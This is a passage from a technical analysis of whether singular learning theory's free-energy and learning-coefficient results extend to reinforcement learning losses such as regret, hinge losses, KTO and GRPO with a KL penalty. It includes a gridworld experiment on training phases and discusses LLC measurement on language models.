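Their theorem gives the free energy of a small region U around a minimum w₀ of the regret, at ω = 1:

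F_n(U) = n G_n(w₀) + λ log n + (terms that grow more slowly than log n),

where λ is the learning coefficient of the regret. The main assumption is that no reachable trajectory earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting point, so that g is never negative. The policy class must also contain an optimal policy. An optimal policy has an average shortfall of zero, so it must give probability zero to every response with a positive shortfall. Its estimated regret is then exactly zero in every sample, and the noise near it dies away with the regret.

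Whether the free energy formula holds can therefore depend on the baseline, even though the baseline does not change the expected gradient. Suppose that A and B are right answers, C is wrong, and an old policy samples all three equally often. Every policy that never produces C is optimal, and with the baseline V* = 1, all these policies have an estimated regret of zero. With a baseline of 1/2, the estimate depends on how an optimal policy divides its probability between A and B. After 1000 samples, the total nG_n typically differs by about 39 between the policy that always answers A and the one that always answers B, although both are optimal. This is the same failure as for hinge losses with evenly split labels.

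The assumption on g holds if transitions are deterministic. A trajectory then depends only on its start and the agent's choices, so some policy could produce it every time, and its return cannot exceed the best expected return. Text generation has deterministic transitions because choosing a token just appends it to the text. The assumption fails for a slot machine that pays 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, because the optimal expected return is 1 and a win returns 2. Tools with unpredictable replies can break the assumption in the same way, and so can a judge that gives the same answer different scores, unless we use its average score.

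The proof also treats the sampling policies as a sequence given in advance that converges to a non-optimal policy. In actual training, each w_i depends on earlier responses, so the responses are not independent. A central limit theorem for dependent data might fix this, but the published proof uses one for independent data. The variance bound also assumes that the ratio π(y|w)/π(y|w_i) has an upper limit. This limit can be very large for long responses. For example, a ratio of 1.1 per token becomes about 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 tokens.

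### Can a softmax policy be optimal?

The theorem requires a compact parameter space, so the logits of a continuous network are finite and the softmax gives every token a positive probability. The policy will therefore sometimes produce a wrong response, so it cannot be exactly optimal unless every response earns the same reward. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can set some probabilities to zero, but the cut-off makes the policy discontinuous in w.

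How much this matters depends on the length of the response. With two possible answers and log-odds of at most 10, the best policy has a regret of 0.000045, so its total expected regret stays below one until n reaches about 22,000. If the response is instead a 500-token text with only one correct version, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the policy gets about 12 per cent of its responses wrong with a logit gap of 20 and about six in a million wrong with a gap of 30.

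We could instead take the best policy within the bounds as w₀ and check whether it satisfies the variance condition. It does in the two-answer case, because the regret rises in proportion to the distance from the boundary and its mean square rises with the square of that distance. Elliott and colleagues allow local minima that satisfy the condition, but their theorem still assumes that the class contains an optimal policy. The formula is therefore plausible but unproved for a language model with bounded weights.

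### The gridworld experiment

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11×11 grid. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns γ^(T−1), with γ = 0.98 in the main experiment, so shorter paths earn more. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random location in the rest. They trained the policy, a network with 15 convolutional layers, using REINFORCE without a baseline. There were only 14,520 possible states, so they could compute the regret exactly.

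Training went through three main phases, with sudden drops in regret between them. The table gives mean LLC estimates over 25 training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

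The LLC rose sharply at each transition, as the theory predicts if training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It then fell gradually during the last phase, while the policy hardly changed. The agents skipped the second phase in runs where γ was 0.99 and the cheese was placed at random in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes.

If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have behaved as if its goal were the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training can favor a simpler but less aligned policy whenever its λ is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret. This inference relies on the hypothesis that gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

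The sampler drew fresh episodes from the current policy at every step, so it measured the geometry of the true regret G, not the estimate G_n. The experiment therefore supports the predicted pattern of stages but does not test the assumptions about noise. The network's softmax output prevents it from representing an optimal policy exactly, and its ReLU units and max pooling make it non-analytic. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and the first two plateaus could be saddle points instead, although noisy training can also leave a local minimum. The first two estimates are therefore less secure than the third.

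Fine-tuning a language model differs from training the gridworld agents in several other ways. The mouse's network had no clipping, group-normalised advantages or KL penalty. The gridworld agents also started with a uniformly random policy, whereas reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model and constrains the policy to stay close to it, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026).

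### Hinge losses and KTO

For hinge losses on a fixed set of preference pairs, the data meet Wang and Yang's requirements, and only the variance condition is in doubt. If there are finitely many responses, each with its own bounded score, the expected hinge loss is piecewise linear in the scores. If only one set of score differences minimizes this loss, K grows at least in proportion to the distance from that minimum, while f changes at most in proportion to it, so the mean square of f is at most a constant times K.

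The same holds for any network that produces bounded scores and can reach the best scores. K is then comparable to a distance, while squared error is comparable to the square of that distance. The hinge therefore has twice the λ of squared error on the same scores. The constant can be large when there are many different pairs, because the corners in their hinge losses average out. The condition fails if the votes on a pair are evenly split and no other comparison fixes its score difference. The condition is unproved for networks that cannot reach the best scores.

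Neither theorem applies to KTO unless we freeze its reference point z₀, which depends on the batch. If the policy could push every response to its preferred extreme, the variance condition would hold as long as no response sat at the threshold. With equal weights and a desirable share of d, the mean square of f for a response is at most 1/|2d − 1| times its mean, a factor of 50 when d is 51 per cent. But the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 1, so a policy usually cannot push all the good ones up at once, and then the condition needs a separate proof. With z₀ frozen and equal weights, the loss lies between 0 and 1, so McAllester's slower bound applies even at the threshold.

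### Reward-weighted likelihoods

More of singular learning theory holds for reward-weighted likelihoods on fixed data than for the other losses in this section. If the weights are bounded and the policy can match the reweighted source, relatively finite variance and the leading terms of the free energy still hold, as shown earlier. Wang and Yang's bound also applies if the log-probabilities are bounded, but the permitted ω is inversely proportional to the largest weight. If exponential weights differ by a factor of e^20 and most responses have weights near the lower end, the bound is uninformative until n is in the hundreds of millions.

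Negative average weights remove these guarantees, and so do weights that follow the current policy, as in iw-SFT.

### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

The theory fits the losses that PPO and GRPO code minimises less well than it fits the regret. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) uses a typical current form of GRPO, with a separate ratio for each token, clipping and a group advantage, but no KL penalty. Neither theorem covers this loss. It has the problems with token ratios, clipping and dependence within groups described earlier, and its baseline is usually below the best possible reward, which brings back the noise between equally good policies. Elliott and colleagues' formula can still describe the regret that such training is meant to reduce, provided that the rewards are fixed functions of the response and the formula's assumptions about the policy class and the samples hold.

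A KL penalty turns out to help. With the penalty, the best policy π* is the reference policy tilted towards high rewards. Use β log Z(x), the best achievable value of the penalised objective, as the baseline. The shortfall of a single response is then

β log Z(x) − R(y) + β log(π(y|w)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log(π(y|w)/π*(y|x)).

The shortfall is zero for every response when π = π*. Its average over responses drawn from π is β KL(π ‖ π*). If the ratio of π* to the sampling policy is bounded, then near π* the mean square of the importance-weighted shortfall is at most a constant times that average. The variance condition therefore holds when the policy class contains π*.

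That condition is easier to satisfy than containing an unpenalised optimum. If rewards are bounded, π* gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so it needs only finite logits. The exact baseline also matters less, because the penalty makes π* the only optimal policy and a different fixed baseline changes only the constant. The shortfall can be negative here, which violates the assumption that g is never negative. The published theorem also does not cover a cost that contains the policy's own log-probability. The calculation suggests that an extension is possible, but it leaves out clipping and the dependence between successive batches.

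### Geometry and prediction

The learning coefficient λ keeps its geometric meaning for every loss with a volume law, whether or not exp(−loss) is a probability. However, its value depends on the loss. The hinge and logistic losses can have different values of λ for the same network and preference data, so a difference between estimates made with different losses need not reflect a difference between the trained models.

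When the variance condition holds, the posterior also trades off loss against λ for a single loss at a stated ω. Without that condition, the volume law still describes the integral of exp(−ωnK), but noise in a real sample can be larger than λ log n.

Losses that are not likelihoods do not define predictive probabilities for the data. A hinge loss gives the two labels weights whose sum varies with the score, so averaging those weights over the posterior does not give probabilities for an annotator's choice. Averaging a policy's own response probabilities still gives a valid policy, but that policy is not guaranteed to predict the data well.

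Watanabe's formulas for the loss on new data also fail, because they rely on the match between noise and curvature. In the V-shaped example, the posterior's average excess loss is close to λ/(ωn), so raising ω can make it arbitrarily small. WAIC fails for the same reason, as it did for reward-weighted losses. Wang and Yang's bound is only an upper limit, so a model with a lower λ need not have a lower error.

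### Measurements on language models

Existing LLC work on language models mostly concerns the next-token loss, which is a negative log-likelihood. Lau and colleagues tested the LLC estimator on transformer language models, among others, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) builds the local posterior for its language models from the same loss. Sampling with this loss on a model tuned with DPO or GRPO would measure the geometry of the next-token loss rather than that of the tuning objective. Such a model is generally not at a minimum of the next-token loss, so the sampler could find lower loss nearby and return a negative estimate. The sampler would have to use the preference loss or the regret instead.

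In their November 2026 paper, Elliott and colleagues present reinforcement learning for large language models as a future application. Timaeus, the non-profit where four of the five authors work, has since uploaded language models to Hugging Face with names that begin with "rl-lm". Judging by its name, one model with a billion parameters was trained on sentiment using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

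Measuring the LLC of the regret in such a model would take a lot of compute. Each gridworld estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in all. At the same settings, a language model writing 500-token answers would generate 72 billion tokens per estimate. Sampling also takes more care than with cross-entropy, because regret has a ceiling, while cross-entropy keeps rising as a model gets worse. A sampler that moves too far from the minimum it started from ends up among policies that are all about equally bad, and its samples there give little information about that minimum.
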